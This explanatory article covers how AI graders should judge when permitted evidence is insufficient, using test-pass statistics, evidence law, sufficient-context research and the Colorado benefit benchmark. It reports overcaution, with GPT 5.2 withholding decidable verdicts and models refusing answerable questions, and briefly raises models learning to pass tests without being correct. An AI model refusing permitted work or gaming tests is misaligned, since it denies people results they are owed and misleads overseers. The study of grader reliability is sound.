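# How AI graders should judge when the permitted evidence cannot settle the question

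## The question, the permitted evidence and the difference between a hint and proof

An AI grader is a program that returns a verdict on a piece of work or a claim, such as whether an answer is right, a summary matches its source or a piece of code works. Developers use graders, also called judges, to compare models, filter training data and supply the reward signal when training new models. A grader that judges whether something is correct or true is called a verifier. People can fill either role too. Whoever sets up a grader usually also decides what material it may look at, such as a transcript, a source document, a fixed set of web pages or the results of a test suite. This material is called the designated evidence. Sometimes it points towards an answer without establishing it, but the grader still returns a firm yes or no.

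An online shop wants code that calculates delivery charges, and a model has written some. A verifier must decide whether the program will charge the right amount on every order the shop receives. The only evidence it may use is one line of output showing whether the code passed all forty tests. That line can settle a narrower question, whether the program returned the expected charge on forty particular orders. A grader that answers the narrower question instead is using the test results as a proxy for correctness.

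The proxy can give the wrong answer to the question in either direction. A program may pass every test and still overcharge for an island that no test mentions, or a correct program may fail because somebody typed last year's tariff into the expected results. Software engineers call whatever decides whether an output is right the test oracle. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that an automated tester can trigger a real attack on a program without recognising it, so any guarantee covers only the kinds of fault that the tester can recognise. Formal proof has a similar limit, because it can show only that a program meets its specification, which may omit the island.

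A pass still has some value as evidence. Under *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011), one of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an item is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters more or less probable. The official note to the rule describes relevance as a relation between an item and the matter to be proved, and borrows a line from an older legal text: "A brick is not a wall." Sufficiency concerns whether the evidence as a whole proves the matter. According to a ruling in the commentary to the Hawaii Revised Statutes, courts should consider sufficiency only when all the individually insufficient items of evidence are in place.

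### Why fix the evidence in advance

There are decent reasons why a verifier often isn't allowed to look at more evidence, even when forty tests leave room for doubt.

The most obvious reason to limit the evidence is to save time and money. Running forty tests takes seconds, while an engineer needs an afternoon to read the code carefully. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), by You, Cai and colleagues, attributes the development of automatic grading largely to this pressure, because human annotation was slow and expensive and annotators disagreed, while scoring against fixed references was cheap and consistent.

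Tests are easier to repeat and fairer when every agent has the same evidence and search tool. Earlier tests of AI research agents let them search the live web, where pages change from week to week and outsiders cannot inspect how the search service works. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Using the same documents, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with one search tool and 70.1% with a better one, so comparing two agents that used different search tools would partly mean comparing the tools.

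Limiting the evidence also protects the grader from manipulation. A programmer can easily add a comment claiming that the code handles every case, whether or not it does. A grader that never sees the comment cannot be misled by it. Similarly, Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of misleading the jury, confusing the issues or wasting time substantially outweighs its value.

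So even a sensible restriction on which evidence counts can leave the grader without enough evidence to settle the question.

### What a pass is worth

A condition is necessary for correctness if every correct program meets it, and sufficient if every program that meets it is correct. Passing the forty tests is neither, because correct programs sometimes fail and incorrect ones sometimes pass. If the tests' expected results were all correct, passing would be necessary but still not sufficient. Most evidence that graders see is similarly inconclusive, so it is more useful to ask how strongly it suggests that a program is correct or incorrect.

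Suppose that 60% of the programs reaching the verifier are correct, that 95% of the correct ones pass, and that 30% of the incorrect ones pass as well. The figures are invented, but they are convenient to count with. Out of a thousand programs:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Incorrect | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

A false positive is an incorrect program that passes the tests, and a false negative is a correct program that fails them. Here, 30% of incorrect programs pass (the false positive rate) and 5% of correct programs fail (the false negative rate). The likelihood ratio of a pass is the share of correct programs that pass divided by the share of incorrect programs that pass, which is 95% divided by 30%, or about 3.2.

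Converting the likelihood ratio into a probability also requires the prior odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule that posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Before the tests, the odds that a program is correct are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Multiplying by 3.17 gives posterior odds of 4.75, which is a probability of about 83%. This matches the table, where 570 of the 690 programs that pass are correct.

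Passing the tests is a fairly good hint that a program is correct, but about one accepted program in six is still wrong. Whether an 83% chance of being correct is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence is suggestive if it favours one answer but leaves the other too likely to rule out for the purpose at hand. It is diagnostic if it is so much more likely under one answer than under the other that it can decide between them. A pass is suggestive when 83% isn't enough, but a failure on the same tests is diagnostic. Failures are fourteen times as common among incorrect programs as among correct ones (70% against 5%), so a failure raises the chance that a program is wrong from 40% to 90%.

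Two mistakes are common with numbers like these. One is to treat a 30% false positive rate as if it meant that 30% of accepted programs were wrong. The courtroom version is called the prosecutor's fallacy. In the encyclopedia's example, a defendant's blood matches a stain, and 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. If there was a 1% chance that he was the source before the match, there is about a 17% chance afterwards, not the 95% that the fallacy would suggest. The other mistake is to ignore how likely a program was to be correct before it was tested. If a weaker model's programs are correct only 10% of the time, passing the same forty tests raises the chance of correctness to about 26%, so most of the programs that pass are still wrong.

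Passing more tests adds less confidence than it seems to. A second suite with the same error rates would raise confidence from 83% to about 94%, but only if the two suites err independently. At the English murder trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died, a paediatrician multiplied the chance of one cot death, 1 in 8,543, by itself to reach 1 in 73 million. This treated the deaths as independent, though deaths in the same family can share causes. An appeal court later overturned the conviction. Errors in test suites can also share causes, since whoever forgot the island in one suite will probably forget it in the next. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) states the limit formally: when a correct program and an incorrect one would both pass every available test, passing doesn't change their relative odds, so there can be a level of confidence that no finite number of tests will reach. In the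 running example, suppose 60 of the 120 incorrect programs that pass have a fault no test of this kind could expose. Further tests can at best eliminate the other 60, so confidence levels off at about 90%.

Passing a test can even be evidence that a program is faulty. *CVeDRL* (2026) considers tests written by a model, which may themselves be wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a test's expected answer is valid and *c* the chance that the test reaches a defect in a faulty program. Correct code passes with probability *p*, and faulty code passes with probability of roughly 1 − *pc*. A pass therefore raises the chance that the code is correct only if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). If *c* is one half, *p* has to exceed two thirds. If *p* is only 60%, correct code passes 60% of the time and faulty code passes about 70% of the time.

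### Four ways evidence falls short

A likelihood ratio measures how far evidence moves the odds, but it does not explain why the evidence falls short. The reason matters because different shortfalls need different repairs. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) stress in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that a claim can be true or false in the world while the evidence at hand cannot settle it. "Not enough information" therefore always describes a claim together with its evidence, not the claim alone.

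The permitted evidence may not help answer the question at all. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) looks at statistical programs written by language models, and at a test that checks only whether such a program runs and returns output of the right type. A program that uses the wrong statistical model passes just as a sound one does, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the pass carries no information about that kind of error. Evidence like this can still look weighty. In the Clark case, the two deaths themselves had a ratio of about 1, since both boys would have died whether the cause was natural or not. With AI agents, the grader often can't access the evidence that would settle the question. For example, when an agent reports that it has updated a customer's record, the grader can read the transcript but can't open the database that holds the record.

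Partial coverage is harder to spot, because all the evidence is on topic. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which country Ali lives in, where the context says he lives in Paris. That could be Paris, Texas. If the context added that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it would settle the question. How much of a gap to tolerate depends partly on the standard applied. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gave several models the same passages about a claim that two named men had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passages confirmed the incident and the sentence but not the names. A 9-billion-parameter model called the claim supported, as the human annotators had, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family answered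 that the evidence was not enough. The larger model had read the instructions more literally, but neither reading is clearly a mistake.

Sometimes the evidence conflicts. For the claim "face masks cause hypoxia", one passage refutes it for healthy people in general, and another adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested a panel of models that had both passages and could choose a "conflicting" verdict, but the panel returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. Xu separates such cases from missing evidence because nothing was missing, so fetching more cannot repair them. This holds for the mask example, where both passages can be right about different people and the problem is that the claim lumps them together. As a general rule it is a little too strong, since a better source sometimes does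 resolve a dispute.

The remaining possibility is that the evidence settles a different question. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), part of a system for rating medical evidence, calls this indirectness. It arises when the studies concern other patients, another dose, or a surrogate outcome measured in place of the one patients care about. For example, randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19. Then the omicron variant took over, laboratory work found that the antibodies neutralised it far less well, and a guideline panel strongly recommended against the drugs. The trials were still sound, but they had tested the drugs against earlier variants. Guyatt and colleagues also distinguish indirectness from conflicting evidence. Researchers with data on both young and old patients can check whether a treatment works differently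 in the two groups, but those with data only on the young have to infer how it works in the old, and that inference may be wrong.

Graders can switch from one question to another on much weaker grounds. In an experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, the claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and the packet contained only passages written for other claims. One passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. The 9-billion-parameter model played two opposing roles, and in both it quoted real text from that passage, unrelated to animals, as a refutation. The same model, acting as auditor, agreed, and the system certified the claim as refuted.

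Richards Heuer, writing for CIA analysts, described a habit that catches much of this. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the analyst takes one item of evidence at a time and asks how well it fits every hypothesis. Most people instead start with their favourite hypothesis and collect whatever fits it. A high temperature, for example, is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness it is. For the delivery program, a grader would ask how often a program with the island fault would also have passed.

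### What a stronger grader can add

Even the best model available, given the same line of output as the verifier, could not separate the 570 correct programs that passed from the 120 incorrect ones that passed, because all 690 look identical in that output. With only that evidence, the best policy for any grader, however capable, is to accept every pass and reject every failure, which gives the right verdict on 850 programs in a thousand, or 85%.

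Ability helps when the evidence contains the answer but is hard to interpret. A full log of inputs and outputs contains more information than the word "pass", and a strong model may notice a suspicious pattern in it that a weak one misses. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), where a judge could look things up, some errors remained even when the search results contained the relevant facts. A more capable judge might have corrected those errors, but it could not have corrected the ones where the results lacked the facts.

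Capable models already know a great deal, so they can be right without support from the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues ran 300 claims a second time with the real evidence removed, leaving only passages written for other claims. The 9-billion-parameter judge still gave a decided verdict on 43 claims, and 27 of those verdicts matched the reference answer. The 27-billion-parameter judge gave a decided verdict on 21, of which 17 matched. Some of the passages may have happened to be relevant, so not every match necessarily came from memory. Joren and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale with the leading models of 2024, which answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient.

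When such a guess is wrong, there is no warning. In one example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a judge working from memory accepted the answer that Chad's flag was a plain green rectangle. It changed its verdict after a search, because the plain green flag had been Libya's.

Whether such guessing is a fault depends on what the grader was asked. A grader asked whether the claim is true can legitimately include background knowledge in its prior odds, just as it would include the fact that 60% of the programs are correct. But if the question is whether this evidence establishes the claim, even the 17 verdicts that the larger judge got right were errors.

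## Checking whether the evidence could settle the question

Before giving any verdict, a grader should check in three steps whether its evidence is enough:

1. List what would have to be established for each possible answer.
2. Mark which of those items the evidence establishes, and quote the passage that does so.
3. Try to describe two situations that fit all the evidence but have opposite answers. If both are plausible, the evidence does not settle the question.

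### The three steps on one case

*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short case about whether a worker in Colorado qualifies for unemployment benefit. The worker quit on 15 May, within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer called the cut permanent and blamed budget constraints. The going rate for the job in that area is $32 to $38.

The first step is to list the requirements. Under the state's rules, the cut must have been unreasonable, and the worker must have objected to it and not accepted the new terms. To judge whether a cut was unreasonable, the adjudicator (the official who decides the claim) considers whether it applied to one worker or to everyone in the same class of job, the state of the economy, the employer's finances, and whether similar workers accepted it. If either requirement is not met, the worker is ineligible,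 so a signed acceptance of the new rate would settle the case regardless of the employer's finances.

Next, the grader marks what the evidence establishes. The size and timing of the cut are clear. The wage fell 29%, to $7 below the bottom of the local range. The evidence includes the employer's explanation but no accounts to support it. It doesn't show whether colleagues took the same cut or whether the worker objected. The worker quit within a week, which suggests an objection, but people also leave quickly because they have found something better.

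For the third step, suppose the employer cut only this worker's pay, and the worker refused the new rate in writing and left when the manager wouldn't restore the old one. Now suppose instead that the firm was close to bankruptcy and cut everyone's pay, that the colleagues all stayed, and that this worker left without complaint for a job already lined up. Both situations fit every sentence of the case, but the worker would qualify only in the first. So the evidence doesn't settle the question, even though a 29% cut leans towards "eligible". Comparing the two situations also shows the need to ask whether the worker objected and who else took the cut.

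The third step is still needed after the second because it catches errors in the list. Some listed items may not matter, since official guides contain many considerations that make no difference to a particular case, and a gap is harmless if filling it could not change the answer. The list can also be too short. Someone who lists "passes all forty tests" as the only requirement for the delivery program will find no gap until they try to imagine a faulty program that passes and think of the island.

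A situation counts as plausible only if it is too likely to ignore for the purpose at hand, which is the same threshold that separates suggestive from diagnostic evidence. Anyone can imagine that a payslip was forged. A benefits office can usually ignore that possibility, but a fraud investigator can't.

When the requirements are precise, a program can do the second step by itself. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) describes a search system that writes facts and links as rules of the form "if A and B, then C". It applies the rules until nothing new follows, and counts the evidence as sufficient if the answer is among the results. For example, to find out when the director of the film *Parasite* was born, the system needs one passage naming the director and another giving his date of birth. If the second is missing, the system lists it as the next thing to look for. The method is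 monotone, which means extra facts never cancel a conclusion, so by itself it would not detect when a later passage contradicts an earlier one. It would also be hard to apply to requirements that use vague words like "unreasonable".

### What "sufficient context" means

The definition from Joren and colleagues covers questions with any kind of answer. A question and a text together have sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance, so a grader can apply the definition to new cases. It allows the reader to combine facts but not to invent links between them. For example, the reader can't conclude that Bob was born in New York just because his mother was, but can if the text adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born there.

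A text can meet the definition even if it is false. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the definition with a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "page not found" 404 error its name. A passage naming CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, counts as sufficient, while a passage explaining what the error means is on topic but insufficient. Yet Robert Cailliau, who worked on the web at CERN in its first years, has called the story of room 404 a myth, so the sufficient passage is false.

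Joren and colleagues accepted this limit deliberately, because a system answering a live question has no answer key to compare the text with. The limit is harmless for a grader that only checks whether a summary matches its source. But a grader asked whether a claim is true has to include the possibility that the source is mistaken among the situations it tries in the third step.

Evidence can settle whether a claim holds by either supporting or refuting it. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) includes instructions for a model that scores the sufficiency of evidence from 0 to 1. Papers that clearly refute a claim get the same top score as papers that clearly support it, and real conflict between papers gets an intermediate score. The model is also warned against counting the papers on each side, because one strong study can outweigh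 several weak ones.

### How well models apply the definition

Joren and colleagues automated the check with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave it one solved example and prompted it to write out the questions a reader would have to answer along the way, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, and to answer them before labelling the text sufficient or insufficient. On 115 cases labelled by hand, the model was right 93% of the time with the solved example and 87% without it. Simply checking whether the known correct answer appeared in the text was right 81% of the time.

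The approach is less accurate on harder questions. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, tested the same kind of rater using GPT-4o. It scored 84% to 88% on two sets of fairly direct questions, but only 59% on the strictest version of a set that requires longer chains of reasoning. They also tried asking a small model five times what information was missing, picking the most typical reply, and having a second model check whether that information was absent. This method scored 72% on the same strict set.

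Naming the missing item also makes a judgement easier to check. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a commercial Google product that does this. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions, and the checking agent reports that it has found information on medication and diet but none on allergies.

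Some of the disagreement is about how strict to be. One of Jain and Garimella's questions asks how much the band Metallica earned from its 2004 tour. According to the text, the band's earnings that year rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. The same model judged the text sufficient on one run and insufficient on another. The official label is "sufficient", but "insufficient" is also defensible, because part of the money could have come from record sales.

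Another question asks who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria. The test's designers had deleted the statement that the government owns the lines, leaving a list of public and private train operators. Jain and Garimella's system judged that a reader could reasonably infer that the operators owned the lines, but the deleted sentence contradicts that inference. On the test set containing this question, their method scored 58%, against 78% for the simple rater. The score rose to 90% once they told the checking model to reject inferences and require explicit statements. A grader's builders therefore have to decide how much inference to allow and state this in its instructions.

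A stricter check also rejects sufficient evidence more often. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) seldom accepts insufficient evidence (its false positive rate is 6.4%), but it rejects 31.6% of sufficient evidence.

Builders with access to a model's internals can also train small classifiers on its internal activity to detect when it has read enough to answer. *Knowing When to Stop* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with asking the model directly, using F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the classifiers scored 91 and asking the model scored 83. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the scores were 88 and 53.

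Without a separate check, models often answer even when the evidence is insufficient. Joren and colleagues found that supplying documents made models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller model, gave wrong answers to 10% of questions without documents and 66% with insufficient documents. Part of that rise may be because the questions with insufficient documents were harder.

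Telling models to decline unanswerable questions helps only partly. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) instructed twelve models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of such questions. They also refused up to 30% of the questions whose answers were in the documents.

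### Removing evidence on purpose

Testing whether a grader detects missing evidence requires cases where evidence is known to be missing. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, made such cases by deleting information from evidence that had been sufficient. They started with claims that three fact-checking models had all judged correctly, removed whole sentences or optional phrases from the evidence, and asked people whether what remained was still enough. Many later tests also delete information from sufficient evidence.

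Deleting part of the evidence sometimes leaves too little to judge a claim. If the evidence says a film came out on 1 October 2011, deleting the year means it can no longer refute the claim that the film came out in 2001. But deleting "four years" from evidence about a man's prison sentence still leaves enough to support the claim that he went to federal prison. Human judgements of whether the remaining evidence is sufficient make up a test set of 3,000 cases called SufficientFacts.

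In 1,000 of the set's cases, all three models still classified the evidence as sufficient after part of it was deleted, and people disagreed in 430 of them. In another 1,000 cases, all three models classified the evidence as insufficient, and people agreed in 972. Atanasova and colleagues chose equal numbers of cases for each pattern of agreement among the models, so 43% is not the overall rate at which models miss deletions. The models detected 63% of the gaps left by missing dates but only 21% of those left by missing adverbs. For example, if "heavily" is deleted, evidence that a writer revised a screenplay no longer supports the claim that he heavily revised it.

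These were small models by today's standards, but the method has a weakness that applies to any model. Deleting a passage makes the evidence shorter, so a grader can score well by treating short evidence as insufficient. Chen, Hua and Xiao found one dataset where counting passages picked out the sufficient evidence in 89% of pairs. In another, counting how many of the question's words appeared in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, but did little better than chance when people had written the unanswerable questions while looking at the passage. A tester can avoid the length problem by replacing the deleted passage with a related one that lacks the needed fact. On more carefully built tests, a leading commercial model ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence in about 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

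### The Colorado benefit cases

The pay-cut case comes from the fullest test so far of whether AI systems decline to decide when facts are missing. Afane and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them its training guide for adjudicators. Of the 250 questions they wrote, 44% included all the necessary facts. The rest left out one to four facts that the decision depended on, so the right answer was "inconclusive".

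Four AI systems from late 2025 received the same statutes and official guidance. With a standard prompt, they did well on complete cases, but on inconclusive cases they were right only 15% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 inconclusive cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Cases with a single missing fact were especially hard, and two systems recognised only 7% of them as inconclusive.

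The standard prompt probably made this worse, because it asked for a "clear determination" and didn't mention "inconclusive" as an option. A stronger prompt told the systems to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing and to name the missing facts. The table shows how often each system was right.

| System | Complete, standard prompt | Inconclusive, standard prompt | Complete, stronger prompt | Inconclusive, stronger prompt |
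|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not reported | not reported |

GPT 5.2 overcorrected, holding back even on cases it could have decided. Afane and colleagues saw the same thing when they combined GPT 5.2 with five established prompting techniques, such as having several copies of the model debate. With added instructions to look for gaps, these combinations were right on 84% to 96% of inconclusive cases but only 50% to 74% of complete ones. Claude, however, improved on both kinds of case with the stronger prompt.

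Their own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), splits the work between three agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first extracts a checklist of requirements from the guide without judging the case. The second marks each requirement as satisfied, with a quote from the relevant passage, or as unaddressed, with a label for whether the gap is critical. The third reviews both lists and can overrule the second. It also checks whether each remaining gap could change the outcome, much like the third step of the check above. If a critical gap remains, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists what is missing.

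SPEC was right on 89% of both complete and inconclusive cases. The same model with the stronger prompt was right on 64% overall. When Afane and colleagues had a single agent do all three jobs in one pass, it reached 78%, so a little over half of the gain did not require separate agents. Removing only the reviewer cut accuracy on inconclusive cases to 70%.

SPEC's value to a real benefits office is less certain. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims, and suggest that SPEC's advantage would probably be larger there. That holds when SPEC is compared with the standard prompts. But if 87% of cases were inconclusive and each system kept its accuracy on each kind of case, GPT 5.2 with the stronger prompt would score about 87%, only two points behind SPEC, compared with nine points in their test. Real files also contain vague and contradictory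 statements, while most of the gaps in the test were facts left out entirely.

### When silence is evidence

Under SPEC's fixed rule, anything the case doesn't mention remains unknown. That suits a four-sentence case description but would be too cautious for a complete register.

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to treat a fact that is missing from a database. The closed-world assumption treats it as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The closed-world assumption usually suits a company's list of its own employees. It would fail for the paper's sample entry for Marie Curie, which lists only her Polish citizenship although she was also a citizen of Russia and France. A source can also be complete on one subject and incomplete on another, so the grader has to choose an assumption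 for each question.

Most sources fall somewhere between the two, and a likelihood ratio measures where. Suppose a register never lists an event that didn't happen, and lists a share *s* of those that did. Then a missing entry is 1/(1 − *s*) times as likely if the event didn't happen as if it did.

The Death Master File, a US register of deaths, shows how much *s* can vary. According to *CenSoc*, a project that links mortality records, the file covers at least 95% of deaths between 1975 and 2005. A missing name therefore gives a likelihood ratio of at least 20 in favour of the person not having died in those years. Coverage later fell sharply, and *Alive or dead* found that after 2011 the file contained only 26.6% of the New York deaths it checked, which gives a ratio of about 1.4.

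If 90% of the people on a list are alive, not finding someone in the death register raises the probability that they are alive to 99.4% with the register's older coverage, but only to 92.5% with its newer coverage. Using the register after 2011 overstated one-year survival, giving a rate of 95.8% when state records gave 86.1%.

Like a very incomplete register, a short article leaves out many true facts. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a brief newspaper profile of a scientist would mention a minor prize in only one of ten cases where she had won it. If the profile doesn't mention the prize, the likelihood ratio in favor of her not having won is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The omission is therefore almost no help to a grader deciding whether she won.

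Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that some arguments from ignorance ("nobody has shown that it happened, so it didn't") are legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak, although philosophers traditionally listed the argument as a fallacy. American courts also accept some of these arguments. A rule in U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence* lets a party use a missing public record to show that something did not happen, if a public office regularly kept such records and a diligent search found none. A similar rule covers business records. In an example from UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)*, a missing sales receipt helps show that an employee took goods without ringing up the sale.

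Both conditions also apply to AI graders. If a log automatically records every command an agent runs, and the grader searches all of it and finds no test run, that is strong evidence that the agent never ran the tests. If the grader has only the agent's summary, and it mentions no test run, that is much weaker evidence, because the agent may have run the tests without mentioning them. In the pay-cut case, silence about an objection would count against the worker only if the claim form had included a question about objections.

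## Giving a verdict, withholding one or asking for more evidence

A program that has passed all forty tests is 83% likely to be correct. Whether the verifier should accept it depends on how much each kind of mistake would cost the shop.

Suppose that accepting an incorrect program costs 10, because customers pay the wrong delivery charge until somebody notices. Rejecting a correct program costs 2, because a programmer has to redo the work. Withholding a verdict costs 1, because it causes a delay and somebody has to follow it up. A correct verdict costs nothing. These figures are invented too, and only their ratios matter.

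### A rule based on costs

If *p* is the chance that the program is correct, passing it costs 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, failing it costs 2 × *p*, and withholding always costs 1. The verifier should choose whichever is cheapest:

- Pass if *p* is above 90%, because 10 × (1 − *p*) is then less than 1.
- Fail if *p* is below 50%, because 2 × *p* is then less than 1.
- Withhold in between.

When a program has an 83% chance of being correct, the expected loss is about 1.74 for passing it and about 1.65 for failing it, so the verifier should withhold a verdict. A program that failed the tests has only a 10% chance of being correct. The expected loss from failing it is about 0.19, so the verifier should fail it.

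C. K. Chow worked out the best rule of this kind for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Engineers call it the reject option, where "reject" means declining to classify a case, not failing it. In general, if the penalty is *A* for a wrong pass, *B* for a wrong fail and *w* for withholding, the grader should pass when *p* is above 1 − *w*/*A* and fail when *p* is below *w*/*B*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) treats the simpler case where both mistakes have a penalty of 1. If the penalty for withholding is 0.2, the grader passes when *p* is above 80% and fails when it is below 20%. The grader doesn't need the exact probability, because 88% and 96% both lead to a pass.

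A grader should withhold a verdict more often when withholding does less harm. If withholding meant a loss of 0.5 for the shop, the verifier would pass a program only if it was at least 95% likely to be correct, and fail one only if that probability was below 25%. If the loss were more than about 1.67, withholding would never be worthwhile, and the verifier would pass every program above 83.3% and fail every program below. The program in question is 82.6% likely to be correct, so a verifier forced to choose would narrowly fail it, even though it is probably correct.

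All this assumes the probabilities are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), the rule is not optimal when the estimates contain errors, and setting a separate threshold for each class can do better. In the running example, the 83% assumes that 30% of incorrect programs pass the tests. If the true figure were 10%, a program that passed would be 93% likely to be correct, and the verifier should accept it. So it is worth measuring a grader's error rates on cases with known answers before choosing its thresholds.

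### What another check is worth

Instead of withholding, the verifier could run a second check. Suppose that 90% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones pass this check, and that its errors are independent of the errors in the tests. The 690 programs that passed the tests would then divide as follows:

| | Pass second check | Fail second check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 513 | 57 | 570 |
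| Incorrect | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 525 | 165 | 690 |

Passing the check raises the chance that a program is correct from 83% to about 98%, and failing it lowers the chance to about 35%, so the verifier can now give a verdict either way. Out of 690 programs, it wrongly passes 12, for a total penalty of 120, and wrongly fails 57, for a total penalty of 114. The average penalty is about 0.34 per program, compared with 1 for withholding a verdict. The check is therefore worth running if doing so adds less than 0.66 per program to the penalty.

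A check has this kind of value only if it can change what the grader does. If the best possible result moved the chance to 88% and the worst moved it to 60%, the verifier would withhold a verdict in both cases, and the shop would have paid for a check that couldn't affect the decision.

The gain also shrinks if the two checks miss the same faults. The second check passes 10% of all incorrect programs, which is 40 of the original 400. If the checks' errors are independent, only 12 of those 40 would also have passed the tests, but if the errors overlap, all 40 could have. The earlier case is worse still, because 60 of the 120 incorrect programs that passed the tests have a fault that neither check can expose, and the 10% figure comes from trials on other faults.

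| | Chance correct after a pass | Chance correct after a fail | Expected cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 98% | 35% | 0.34 |
| All 40 incorrect programs had also passed the tests | 93% | 42% | 0.74 |
| 60 programs have a fault neither check can expose | 89% | 51% | 1.00 |

In the last row, the verifier should withhold a verdict regardless of what the second check finds, so the check is useless. Someone who assumed the two checks were independent would expect the second to reduce the loss by two thirds.

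### Four policies

When the designated evidence doesn't settle the question, a grader can follow one of four policies. It can give a verdict anyway, treat "not shown to be correct" as a fail, withhold and name what is missing, or go beyond the evidence it was given. For the thousand delivery programs, they compare like this:

| Policy | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
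| Always decide, following the tests | 120 | 30 | 0 | 1,260 |
| Fail whatever is not shown to be correct | 0 | 600 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Withhold and name what is missing | 0 | 30 | 690 | 750 |
| Run the independent second check | 12 | 87 | 0 | 294, plus 690 checks |

Different penalties would change the ranking. If the penalty for a wrong pass were only 2, always deciding would incur a total penalty of 300, while withholding would still incur 750. So always deciding suits cases where mistakes do little harm or somebody has to act immediately. It also suits comparisons over many cases. A developer who wants to know which of two models writes better programs can tolerate many wrong verdicts, provided they affect both models equally. The errors may favor one model if, for instance, it has learned to write programs that pass tests without being correct.

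Courts use the second policy when they assign a burden of proof. A prosecutor who hasn't proved the charge loses, even if nobody has shown that the defendant is innocent. This policy works best when wrongly accepting a claim does a lot of harm and the party under examination can easily supply the evidence. An agent that says it ran the tests can attach the log, and if unsupported statements always fail, its developers have a reason to make it attach the log. Whenever wrongly failing a claim does less harm than withholding a verdict, failing it is better than withholding, however likely the claim is to be true.

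A "fail" can mean that the grader found a fault or merely that it lacked proof, so the grader should tell the reader which. Graders also sometimes apply a burden of proof that nobody asked for, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the Colorado benefit cases.

Withholding a verdict and naming the missing evidence is the best option when somebody can supply that evidence. An engineer told that "no test covers delivery to islands" only has to write one test, rather than read the whole program as they would after a bare "insufficient evidence". Because this means less work for the engineer, it makes withholding worthwhile more often. But a model may not withhold a verdict even when it has the option. The panel could have returned "conflicting" for the face-mask claim, for example, but it returned "refuted". A rubric also needs a rule for how a criterion that nobody can assess counts towards the score.

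The remaining policy is to go beyond the designated evidence. This is best when the grader can get the missing fact elsewhere and the person who asked wants to know what is true, not only what the supplied material shows.

### Judges that look for themselves

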